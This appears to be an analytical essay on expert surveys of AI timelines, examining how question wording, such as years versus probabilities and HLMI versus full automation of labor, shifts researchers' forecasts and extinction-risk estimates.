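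Adamczewski has little confidence that the median is better than the mean, and chose it mainly for convenience. Taking the median of the probabilities for each year gives the same curve as taking the median of the years for each probability, which isn't true of the mean. The mean of the years would also be useless here, because a few enormous answers would dominate it. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' data, the median answer was 50 years until a 50% chance of a broad system that can do 99% of tasks, while the mean answer was 106 years. The median of their fitted curves gave 56 years.

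The geometric mean of odds is another option, and it gives more weight to extreme forecasts. For two forecasts of 10% and 1%, it gives 3.2%. Lowering the second forecast to 0.1% reduces the result to 1.0%, while the ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%. But a single forecast of 0% makes the geometric result 0%, and for nearly every year many of ESPAI's fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%.

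### What a lottery check would change

A lottery check would come before curve fitting, so it could remove slips and false dates that would distort the curve. It could also supply extra points to fit. If ESPAI had our researcher's quartiles as well as the original three answers, the shape of a flexible curve would depend much less on guesswork.

Removing random slips would matter less for a large group. Suppose each person's stated probability of HLMI by 2045 differs from their belief by a random error of typically 15 percentage points. Across 1,714 people, these errors would nearly cancel, leaving the mean off by about 0.4 points. Errors that most people make in the same direction don't cancel, however many people answer. A check could correct some of these, such as ranges that are too narrow, but it could also add one. If a dislike of unknown odds lowered everyone's matching probability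 by 7.5 points, the group's mean would fall by the same amount.

Narrow ranges would matter for LEAP, which divides the total variance in its forecasts into uncertainty within each expert's forecast and disagreement between experts. For an average of individual curves,

total variance = mean of the experts' variances + variance of the experts' means.

Across the survey's questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance to each expert's own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. If two experts give mean dates of 2040 and 2060, each with a standard deviation of 10 years, uncertainty and disagreement each contribute 100 to the variance. If a lottery check showed that both standard deviations should be 20 years, the uncertainty part would rise to 400, or 80% of the total, while the disagreement part would stay at 100.

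A survey team could learn whether such errors are common by checking a random sample of respondents. Interviewing 60 people for half an hour each would take 30 hours. If the resulting changes in individual probabilities had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the team could estimate the average change to within about 4 points. Complement tests in the same interviews would help to distinguish real corrections from ambiguity aversion.

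Even a perfect lottery check wouldn't change who answers the survey. Among LEAP's respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of the people invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the responses to correct for this, and the results did not change meaningfully. In the 2018 conference survey, attendees of the human-level AI conference gave earlier dates than attendees of the two larger conferences. A lottery check could confirm that both groups meant what they said, but the analysts would still have to decide how much weight to give each group and whether to report the mean or the median.

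## Asking for a year or asking for a probability

Every ESPAI date combines answers to two kinds of question, whether analysts report the mean or the median. Some respondents get fixed-probabilities questions and answer with years (the "year group"). The others get fixed-years questions and answer with probabilities (the "probability group"). Everyone keeps the same kind of question throughout the survey. Because ESPAI assigns people to the groups at random, a large gap between the groups' answers must come from how the survey asks.

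### The gap in 2023

Adamczewski tabulates the 2023 answers before any curve fitting. The table compares the two groups' median answers for HLMI. Values marked "about" are linearly interpolated between two of the year group's medians.

| Years after the survey | Chance of HLMI, year group | Chance of HLMI, probability group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | not asked |
| 10 | about 23% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
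| 40 | about 77% | 50% |
| 50 | 90% | not asked |

The year group put a 10% chance at 5 years and a 50% chance at 20. The probability group put them twice as far away, at 10 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues found the same ratio after fitting and pooling the curves, with a 50% chance at 17 years for the year group and 34 for the probability group.

People within each group disagree far more than this. In the year group, the middle 70% of answers for the 50% point ranged from 7 to 50 years away. In the probability group, the middle 70% of answers for the chance of HLMI within 20 years ranged from 4% to 75%. But a large sample doesn't average out a shift that affects one whole group.

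The gap also appears for full automation of labor (FAOL). The year group's medians were 40 years for a 10% chance and 70 years for a 50% chance, which implies a chance of about 23% within 50 years. The probability group's median estimate of the chance within 50 years was 10%.

The median respondent in the probability group gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. In the year group, at least 85% of people said the chance would reach 50% in 2043 or earlier. The probability group's median for 2073 was 90%, and Adamczewski notes that 2073 is much later than even the 85th percentile of the year group's answers for when the chance would reach 90%.

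### Other rounds and another survey

The probability group also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that the 2016 gap appeared among AI experts and, during preparation of the survey, among workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The gap is therefore not limited to AI researchers, but AI Impacts called the evidence "modest" and had not seen the bias anywhere else.

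A separate survey in 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found the gap again. Zhang and colleagues asked 289 researchers about a slightly weaker version of HLMI, then regressed the logarithm of each person's time until a 50% chance on the kind of question and personal characteristics. The coefficient for the year group was −0.570. The paper describes this as 57% shorter, but because the scale is logarithmic, the times were e^(−0.570), or 0.57, times as long, which is 43% shorter. Given the standard error, the reduction could be anywhere from about 17% to 61%, a range that includes the halving seen in 2023. Zhang and colleagues warn that none of their regression results would remain statistically significant after a correction for testing many variables at once, but this matters less for an effect that an earlier survey had already found.

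For the 2024 round, Portfolio reports a single HLMI date, 2042, and doesn't separate the two groups. The date moved 13 years between 2022 and 2023, and five years between 2023 and 2024. Both changes are smaller than the 17-year gap between the groups in 2023. A survey team that switched from one kind of question to the other between rounds could therefore create or hide a trend of that size.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) used both kinds of question about a different event, the existence of an AI system that can perceive and feel. In May 2024, 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults took part.

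| By | Researchers, year group | Researchers, probability group | Public, year group | Public, probability group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2034 | about 18% | 25% | about 18% | 30% |
| 2100 | 90% | 70% | over 90% | 60% |

The gap is in the same direction as in ESPAI for 2100, but in the opposite direction for 2034, where the probability group gave the higher chance. After fitting curves to the answers, the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups' median dates (*p* = 0.88). Fixed-years questions therefore don't always produce later dates.

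### Why the answers differ

Laboratory work on named periods does little to explain the ESPAI results. People usually assign a higher probability to a period when it is named, which would make the probability group's dates earlier.

The years on the form may act as anchors. Fixed-years questions about HLMI list 10, 20 and 40 years. A respondent may take the list as a hint about the sensible range and give the first year a low chance, whatever that year is. Zhang and colleagues' surveys tested this by accident. In 2016, the fixed-years questions about narrower milestones listed 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2019 they listed 1, 5 and 10, so ten years went from the first option to the last. The table shows medians for four milestones where the effect is clear.

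| Milestone | 2016: years to a 50% chance | 2016: chance within 10 years | 2019: years to a 50% chance | 2019: chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 5.5 | 55% | 10 | 80% |
| Write a good college history essay | 7 | 25% | 10 | 85% |
| Recognise an object after seeing it once | 8 | 25% | 10 | 60% |
| Write simple Python code | 10 | 50% | 10 | 70% |

For folding laundry, the year group became more pessimistic between the surveys, while the probability group became more optimistic about the next ten years. The gap between the groups also changed across fifteen of the milestones in both surveys. In 2016, the probability group gave ten of them a lower chance of being reached within ten years than the year group's answers implied, and two a higher chance. In 2019, it gave six a lower chance and eight a higher one. The usual gap had disappeared for these milestones, but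 it remained in the 2019 survey's HLMI question, which still listed distant years.

This is only suggestive, because each median comes from just 10 to 29 people. The 2019 survey also asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public" instead of when it would be feasible, but the wording changed for both groups.

Anchoring on the listed years can't explain the gap for FAOL. The year group put the 50% point 70 years away, beyond the last year on the probability group's list. If the list had shifted the probability group's estimates towards nearer dates, or led them to give its last year a high chance, their answer for 50 years would have been above the year group's 23%, but it was 10%.

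Respondents also seem to round, since the year group's medians of 5, 20 and 50 years are all round numbers. Someone who types "20" might mean anything from 15 to 35 if the alternatives they consider are 10 and 50. Rounding probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because nearly everyone would have to mean 35 and round down, and people who think in round numbers should round up about as often.

Many people in the probability group answered exactly 0% or 100%. At least half gave FAOL a 0% chance within ten years, and at least 15% gave it a 0% chance within 50. More than a quarter were certain that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2073. These answers are probably too extreme, but they can't explain the gap in the HLMI medians, which stay at 10%, 30% and 50% whether the lowest answers are 0% or 3%. They also have little effect on the average, which would rise by less than half a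 point if 15% of people had answered 3% instead of 0%.

The missing "never" option is a more serious problem, because only the probability group can easily express a doubt that HLMI will ever come. People in the year group may leave that doubt out and name dates assuming HLMI arrives. Grace and colleagues accepted "never" when people typed it, and replaced it with 100 million years in the 2023 data. This explains the mean of about 457,000 years for the 90% point, since four such entries among roughly 860 people would produce it. When Müller and Bostrom offered a box for "never", 28 of 170 people ticked it for the 90% question. Their respondents and definition were different, but the contrast suggests that many people with these doubts don't report them when the form has no such box.

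If the year group ignored a chance *n* of "never", the probability group's answers should equal the year group's multiplied by 1 − *n*. The same *n* should fit all three dates, but for HLMI it would have to be 57% at ten years, 40% at twenty and 35% at forty, and even 35% is high. Ignoring "never" could explain part of the gap at forty years, but not most of the gap at ten.

It fits the survey on subjective experience better. Researchers in the two groups gave 90% and 70% for 2100, which implies that *n* is 22%. Asked directly about "never", researchers gave it a median chance of 10% and a mean of 29%. For the public, the implied *n* is at least 33%, and the direct answers had a median of 25% and a mean of 37%. The survey's form didn't let the year group choose "never", which *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* warns may have made their dates too early.

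Another possible explanation is that some respondents misread the probability question. In the 2023 ESPAI, the analysts removed 555 answers in which the probabilities fell over time, which is impossible for a cumulative distribution. They removed another 117 whose probabilities added up to 100%, from people who had given falling probabilities elsewhere. These respondents had probably read "within 20 years" as "between 10 and 20 years" and divided 100% among the periods. If nearly all these answers came from the probability group, about one in thirteen of that group's answers showed this mistake.

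The filter catches only some of the people who misread the question. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance in the first ten years, 20% in the next ten and 40% in the twenty after that. The correct cumulative answers are 10%, 30% and 70%, which put the median at about 30 years. If the respondent types 10, 20 and 40 instead, the numbers rise, so the analysts keep them and place the median beyond 40 years. The filter can also widen the gap. If people who misread the question expect HLMI soon, they give the first period the largest number, so the analysts remove their answers but keep the answers of people who misread it and expect HLMI later.

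Finally, some respondents may not have a single curve. Someone might consider any probability from 30% to 50% reasonable for HLMI within 20 years. They might give the cautious 30% when asked for a probability, but say 20 years when asked when the chance will reach 50%, because that is the earliest date at which 50% seems defensible to them. These answers match the two medians in the 2023 data. But the explanation fits this well only because it assumes that people use opposite ends of their range for the two questions, and ESPAI does not test whether they do.

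### How to tell the explanations apart

Several of these explanations could be true at once. A survey team could test them by changing one feature of the form at a time for randomly chosen respondents.

| Change to the form | Result | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| List 5, 10 and 20 years for some people, and 20, 40 and 80 for others | The chance within 20 years is higher on the first form | Anchoring on the listed years |
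| Ask everyone for the chance of "never" before asking for dates | The gap shrinks, mostly at distant dates | Hidden doubts about arrival |
| Show that "within 20 years" includes the first ten, and test whether people understand | The probability group's dates become earlier | Misreading of cumulative chances |
| Also ask for the chance that HLMI will *not* be feasible within 20 years | The two chances sum to well below 100% | A range of beliefs |
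| Let people choose a year on a slider without round numbers marked | The year group's dates become later | Rounding down |

ESPAI's anonymised answers are public. Without running a new survey, an analyst could drop everyone in the probability group whose three answers ever sum to 100% and check whether the gap shrinks.

A lottery check would also help, because the interviewer could offer both groups the same choice between a bet on HLMI within 20 years and a 50% wheel. If people's choices match their earlier answers, the median respondent in the year group will be indifferent, and the median respondent in the probability group will choose the wheel. If the two groups choose alike, at least one kind of question has distorted what people report. The interviewer would have to include people who had given no earlier answer, since a number someone has just given can influence their choice. Dislike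 of unknown odds would push both groups towards the wheel, but it shouldn't create a difference between them.

### The same people three years later

The gap between the two questions may be just one sign of unsettled beliefs if people's answers change as much from one survey to the next as from one question to the other. Zhang and colleagues matched 49 researchers who answered the same kind of question about HLMI in 2016 and 2019, with the same definition and listed years.

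| Median answer | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| **Year group (27 people)** | | |
| Years to a 10% chance | 17 | 20 |
| Years to a 50% chance | 47 | 40 |
| Years to a 90% chance | 97 | 100 |
| **Probability group (22 people)** | | |
| Chance within 10 years | 2% | 1% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| Chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |

The year group's median moved from 2063 to 2059, with no sign of a general shift (*p* = 0.86). The probability group's chance of HLMI within 40 years fell by more than half, even though the deadline was three years later in the second survey (*p* = 0.03 across the three questions). The pooled date for all 49 people moved from 2062 to 2076, but this change was not statistically significant. Researchers who asked only for years would have reported stable opinions, while those who asked only for probabilities would have reported growing doubt.

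The gap between the groups was larger than the change within either. For HLMI within 40 years, the year group's answers imply a chance of about 41% in 2016 and 50% in 2019, a rise of 9 points, while the probability group's answer fell by 12 points. The groups were 19 points apart in 2016 and 40 points apart in 2019. With so few people, some of that gap could come from who happened to be in each group.

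These medians are also weak evidence of how consistent individuals were. If half of the year group had moved their dates 20 years earlier and the other half 20 years later, the test could still have found no general shift. A changed answer after three years may also reflect new evidence about AI rather than an unstable belief. To measure instability, a survey team would have to ask again after a few weeks, before much new evidence had appeared, and give some people the other kind of question the second time.

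### Which group came closer to events

Consistency over time and agreement between the groups don't show whether a forecast is accurate. Zhang and colleagues compared the number of milestones AI had reached by the start of 2022 with the number their pooled curves predicted. The 2016 curves predicted 3.9 and AI had reached two, while the 2019 curves predicted 1.7 and AI had reached one. Both results were well within the range expected by chance. If anything, the forecasters had expected slightly too much, though the 2016 questions were about what would be feasible, and a laboratory may never attempt something it could do.

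The dates of the two successes give the opposite impression, but when only two milestones have been reached, they will tend to be ones that came early. AI beat top players at Texas hold 'em poker in July 2019, about two years before the pooled 50% date from 2016. It beat the human benchmark on Atari games in March 2020, and the pooled date for that was late 2033. The forecasts for milestones still outstanding have to count too. One such milestone was beating the best human players at Angry Birds, which the year group of 2016 had thought 90% likely within seven years.

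More recent reviews find that AI progress has been faster than forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by researchers, practised forecasters, company leaders and the public with about 18 months of progress, and found that most had expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far. Todd had forecast that AI systems would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. They scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In the 2024 ESPAI round, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes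 equations of fluid flow.

Todd doesn't compare fixed-years with fixed-probabilities questions, and many of the forecasts in the review, such as those of LEAP's benchmark scores, come from neither kind. Nobody appears to have published separate scores for the two ESPAI groups. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which kind of question gets more accurate answers, so they give both equal weight.

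The raw answers from 2016 are weak evidence about which wording produces more accurate forecasts. The year group's median for a 50% chance at poker was three years, almost exactly how long AI took, while the probability group gave only a 70% chance within ten years. Both groups put the 50% point for Atari ten years away, which was too late. For proving theorems that leading mathematics journals would publish, the year group gave a 10% chance within ten years and the probability group 5%. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. The year group was closer on poker and theorems, but these three milestones are a biased sample because AI has already reached them all.

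A fairer test is now possible, because the ten-year forecasts made in 2016 reached their deadline in mid-2026. Zhang and colleagues' tables give both groups' answers for twenty milestones. The probability group's median ten-year probabilities add up to about 8 milestones, and the year group's answers imply about 12. Judges could count how many of the twenty were feasible by the deadline. A count well above ten would be evidence for the year group's answers, and one well below ten for the probability group's. Given the recent pace of AI progress, the count is probably above ten.

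Even if the group asked for years clearly scored better, that wouldn't show that fixed-probabilities questions measure beliefs better. Suppose a researcher believes that a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. A fixed-years question records this correctly, while a fixed-probabilities question leads the researcher to answer "10 years". If the milestone arrives after eight years, the distorted answer looks better because the distortion partly cancels the error in the researcher's belief. When progress is faster than expected, anything that makes the dates earlier will improve the score, including halving every answer. The same distortion would make the score worse if progress slowed.

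The milestones aren't independent tests either. The same advances in language models made essays, translation and Python code feasible, so twenty results may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones. It is also unclear whether success on near-term milestones carries over to HLMI. In the 2019 survey, people who expected the narrower milestones early did not tend to expect HLMI early (*p* = 0.70).

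Forecasters have recently tended to expect too little, so someone who only wants the best prediction has some reason to lean towards the year group's earlier dates. That reason doesn't apply to someone who wants to know what AI researchers believe. In 2023 ESPAI published a single date for HLMI, 2047, which doesn't show how much the two groups differed. A pensions ministry would learn more from seeing both groups' dates, 2040 and 2057.

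## Describing the same milestone in different words

The dates of 2040 and 2057 are both for HLMI, machines that can do every task. Roughly three in ten of the people ESPAI asks about human-level AI get a question about full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could do every occupation. In 2023 the 50% date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. That 69-year gap is about four times the 17-year gap between people who answered with years and people who answered with probabilities.

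### Does one milestone imply the other?

HLMI exists when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL exists when all occupations are "fully automatable", meaning that machines "could be built" to do each one better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions include the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

An occupation is either one large task or a collection of smaller ones. If nursing is a single task, machines that can do every task can nurse. If it is a collection, such as giving injections and calming patients, machines that outperform people at each part can do everything a nurse does. Grace and colleagues therefore reason that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) seems either to imply full automation of labor (FAOL) or to mean that it is close.

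"Every task" includes coordinating the other tasks in a job. If a hospital had one machine for injections and another for calming patients, deciding which patient comes first would also be a task, so a machine could do that too. Cost is a better reason to expect FAOL later, because running a hundred specialised machines could cost more than employing one nurse even if each machine were cheaper at its own task. This might delay FAOL by a few years, but it could hardly delay it by 69, since designing a cheaper combined machine is itself a task that machines would by then do better than people.

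The implication is weaker in the other direction. Some tasks belong to no occupation, so machines could reach FAOL without being able to do everything. FAOL also requires only that machines *could be built*, whereas HLMI requires machines that *can* do the work. Anyone who accepts this reasoning should think FAOL at least as likely as HLMI by any year *t*:

*F*(*t*) for FAOL ≥ *F*(*t*) for HLMI.

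The 2023 forecasts break this rule. The pooled chance of HLMI reaches 50% in 2047, but the pooled chance of FAOL doesn't reach 20% until 2051.

Respondents may have understood FAOL differently from the way the survey defines it. The question tells people to ignore adoption, but in ordinary speech "automation of labor" suggests that machines have already taken over the work. Sarma and colleagues, in a report on AI forecasts, describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, so some respondents to a 15-minute survey probably read it that way too.

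That reading would justify a later date, but perhaps not one so much later. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi asks whether respondents really expect people to have machines that do everything better and then barely use them for generations. During that time, the machines could do AI research better and more cheaply than people.

### The gap in four rounds

The fourth round of ESPAI took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The number in the title is the number of people in the analysis. According to Portfolio.hu (2026), the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of authors from the same six venues as in 2023. It received 2,052 responses (10%) and then removed people it had invited by mistake.

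| Round | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap in years | Wait for FAOL divided by wait for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

The gap of 56 years is the smallest so far, but only because both dates are now closer. The ratio of the wait for FAOL to the wait for HLMI has grown in every round. The survey team still doesn't know why the gap is so large.

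The 2024 dates may also be outdated. The answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that its panel's expectations of AI's impact had risen over the previous nine months.

Curve fitting didn't create the gap, because it is already there in the raw answers. These are the medians from 2023, as Adamczewski tabulates them:

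| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years to a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years to a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years to a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

The median answer for HLMI within 20 years was a 30% chance, but only about 15% of the people asked about FAOL gave it at least that chance. In 2016, Grace and colleagues recorded even longer median waits for FAOL of 50, 100 and 200 years for the same three probabilities.

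### Other differences between the questions

Random assignment again rules out differences between the people, but the questions differ in more than the words "task" and "occupation".

Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". People asked about FAOL could allow for wars or other disasters that stop research. Suppose that HLMI and FAOL would arrive together unless a disruption prevented both. The chance of FAOL within 20 years would then be the chance of HLMI multiplied by the chance of no disruption. Lowering the median answer from 30% for HLMI to 2% for FAOL would take a 93% chance of disruption, and lowering the mean from 35% to 12% would take about 65%. Few researchers can think disruption that likely, so the missing assumption probably explains only a small part of the gap.

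The questions that come before FAOL may matter more. Respondents first give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then think of an occupation that will be among the last machines can take over, and give a date for it. FAOL can't come before the last occupation, so they have practically named the earliest date they can give for FAOL.

Suppose our first researcher, whose median for HLMI is 2039, chooses childcare and gives it a 50% chance of being automated by 2070. The researcher's median for FAOL can't be earlier than 2070. But looking after children is also a task, so the same limit applies to the median for HLMI, and 2039 was too early. On this account, people asked about HLMI forget the hardest tasks. Support theory predicts this, since naming a job that is hard to automate brings to mind more reasons why the milestone might not have been reached.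 People may also give too much weight to a hard job they have just thought about, which would make the FAOL dates too late. Starting with truck drivers could instead anchor people on early dates.

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far their own areas of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in them. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach that level in 19 years. That is close to the 24-year wait for HLMI and far from the 93-year wait for FAOL. However, both milestones depend on the slowest area, not the median one, so the 19-year figure supports the HLMI date less than it seems to.

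A survey team could separate these explanations by randomising each feature. Some respondents would get the FAOL question without the list of occupations, some would get it with the assumption about science, and some of those asked about HLMI would first name the hardest task they could think of. If the last group gave dates near 2100, forgotten tasks would explain most of the gap.

An interviewer could offer one expert two bets for the same prize, one on HLMI by 2060 and one on FAOL by 2060. If HLMI implies FAOL, the FAOL bet wins whenever the HLMI bet does, so the expert should never prefer the HLMI bet. This comparison doesn't need a wheel, and a dislike of unknown odds should affect both bets about equally. If the expert prefers the HLMI bet, the interviewer can ask which job machines couldn't do if they could do every task. The answer would show whether the expert means something different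 by the two terms or has made a mistake.

### Pooling the two answers

Adamczewski argues that anyone who reports a headline date should pool the answers about HLMI and FAOL. The definitions are so similar that people should, in principle, give the same forecast for both. Reporting the results separately also lets readers pick the one they like. Of the 20 articles on the first two pages of Google Scholar citations of the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

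Adamczewski also argues that if a wording effect is a reason to separate HLMI from FAOL, it should be a reason to separate the answers of people who gave years from those of people who gave probabilities. Those answers differ too, but ESPAI's analysts already combine them.

The pooled forecast gives the two milestones equal weight, even though more than twice as many people answered the HLMI question, and its 50% date is 2073. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement, and there are good reasons for doubt. If many respondents took FAOL to include adoption, 2073 mixes dates for two different events. The equal weights are also a choice, and adding a third description of the milestone would move the pooled date even if no researcher had changed their mind about AI. The pooled date is most useful to someone who has to give a single number and would otherwise quote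 only the HLMI date.

Pooling also affects how divided the experts seem. In the pooled forecast for 2103, the middle half of respondents give probabilities from 25% to 100%. Part of that range comes from the wording, which is why Adamczewski says that purists might call expert opinion unstable rather than say that experts disagree.

By a rough calculation, the choice between HLMI and FAOL accounts for only about 15% of the variance in answers about the chance within 20 years. The middle 70% of answers run from 4% to 75% for HLMI and from 0% to 30% for FAOL. If the answers followed bell curves, their standard deviations would be about 34 and 14 points, and the average variance within a question would be about 690. The two means are each about 11 points from their midpoint, which adds about 125. The real answers don't follow bell curves, but most of the spread clearly comes from differences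 among people who read the same wording.

Researchers who give different probabilities may not have settled beliefs that conflict. Two researchers with the same vague impression could type 20% and 50%, and only a retest could show whether they disagree or their answers are unstable.

### Three questions about extinction

Answers about human extinction varied much less with the wording. In the 2023 ESPAI, each respondent got one of three questions, chosen at random, about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The table combines figures from AI Impacts and Grace and colleagues.

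| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, at any time | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The median for loss of control is twice as high as the others, but this exaggerates the difference. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them say 10% or more. The share who did so was 47% for the general question and 51% for the question about control. With samples of this size, a four-point difference could easily be due to chance.

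The same jump occurred between rounds. Portfolio.hu reports that the median answer to the general question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. A journalist could truthfully write in a headline that researchers' estimate of the risk had doubled, although their answers had hardly changed. The 2024 answers also varied widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives quartiles of 1% and 25%.

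These three questions differ in meaning as well as wording, so they aren't a clean test of wording. Catastrophes within 100 years are only some of those that could happen at any time, so the question with the time limit should get a probability no higher than the one without it, and it did. Loss of control is also only one way AI could cause extinction, so the question that names it shouldn't get a higher probability than the general one, but its mean and median answers were both higher. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

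A fourth question, which nearly everyone answered, produced a larger difference. Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the worst outcome was 9%, and 38% of people gave it at least 10%. Assuming that HLMI will exist should have raised the mean, and "extremely bad" could include more than extinction, yet the mean was well below 16.2%.

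People's tendency to start from equal shares could explain this. A yes/no question pulls answers towards 50%, while five options pull them towards 20%. If *b* is the average underlying belief and *w* is the weight on equal shares, then

- general question: (1 − *w*)*b* + *w*/2 = 16.2%
- five outcomes: (1 − *w*)*b* + *w*/5 = 9%.

Subtracting gives 0.3*w* = 7.2%, so *w* is 0.24 and *b* is about 5.5%. This calculation assumes that both questions refer to the same event, which is only roughly true, but it shows how a modest pull could produce most of the higher mean.

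### What people mean by 5%

Grace argues that the finding about extinction is robust because four questions gave medians of 5% or 10%. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so the medians don't depend on people who were already worried about AI.

However, people would also give similar answers to different questions if they used 5% as a stock phrase for "unlikely", and agreement between wordings can't rule this out. Grace discusses the concern that people with little practice using probabilities may say 5% when 0.01%, or something far smaller, would describe their view better. In a survey on existential risk that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, people's estimates did change with the wording of a question.

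The format of the answer could matter. "5%" and "1 in 20" are the same number, but a box marked with a percent sign encourages people to enter whole numbers, and someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 has to convert that to 0.01%. Tiny chances are easier to write as "1 in" some number. This format might make them too easy to write, because adding a zero takes no effort and divides the probability by ten. A difference between the formats would show that at least one of them distorts people's answers, but not which one.

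Practised forecasters do use fractions of a percent. In a 2022 study cited by Grace and colleagues, 88 superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The study also included 59 experts on AI, nuclear and biological risks, and the AI specialists among them gave a median of 3%.

A lottery check can't use a prize here, because nobody could collect it after human extinction. The interviewer can instead ask which is more likely, extinction caused by AI or ten heads in a row from a fair coin, which has a chance of about 1 in 1,000. Someone who answered 5% and then chooses the coin has contradicted themselves, because their choice implies a probability at least 50 times lower. The interviewer could then change the number of heads, for example to five (about 3%) or fifteen (about 1 in 33,000), until the person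 finds the two events equally likely. The person doesn't have to express this judgment as a percentage or as odds, although they may also misjudge how unlikely a run of heads is.

### A share of the panel or a probability

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, had a different problem with wording. One of its questions described several scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform anything.

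The experts predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the closest match to reality, not how likely each scenario was. On average, they expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario and 28% to choose the slow one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented these figures as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

Critics, including a blogger known as titotal, objected that an expected share of votes isn't a probability. The difference can be large. Each expert in this table would answer 23%:

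| What the expert believes | Chance that most of the panel chooses "rapid" |
|---|---|
| Exactly 23% of the panel will choose it | 0% |
| There is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it, and otherwise nobody will | 23% |
| There is a 46% chance that just over half will choose it, and otherwise almost nobody will | About 46% |

If the panel were sure to be unanimous, the two numbers would be the same. But the panel is likely to disagree about a scenario that combines novels, research, software and medicine, because AI could match one part and miss another. An expert who is certain that AI will fall short of the full description could still expect a quarter of the panel to consider that description the closest match.

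In response to the criticism, the institute changed the wording in the announcement and the full report by Murphy and colleagues. In the corrected text, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to pick the rapid scenario. The new wording also describes the scenario as matching *some* of the listed achievements, since a panellist can choose the closest scenario without believing that all of it has come true.

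An answer of 23% to the institute's 2025 question doesn't correspond to any particular wheel. For a bet that most of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, the matching probability could be anywhere from 0% to about 46%. The 2026 question about artificial general intelligence doesn't have this problem because it asks how likely a majority of the panel is to agree, so an answer of 80% corresponds to a wheel that is 80% orange.
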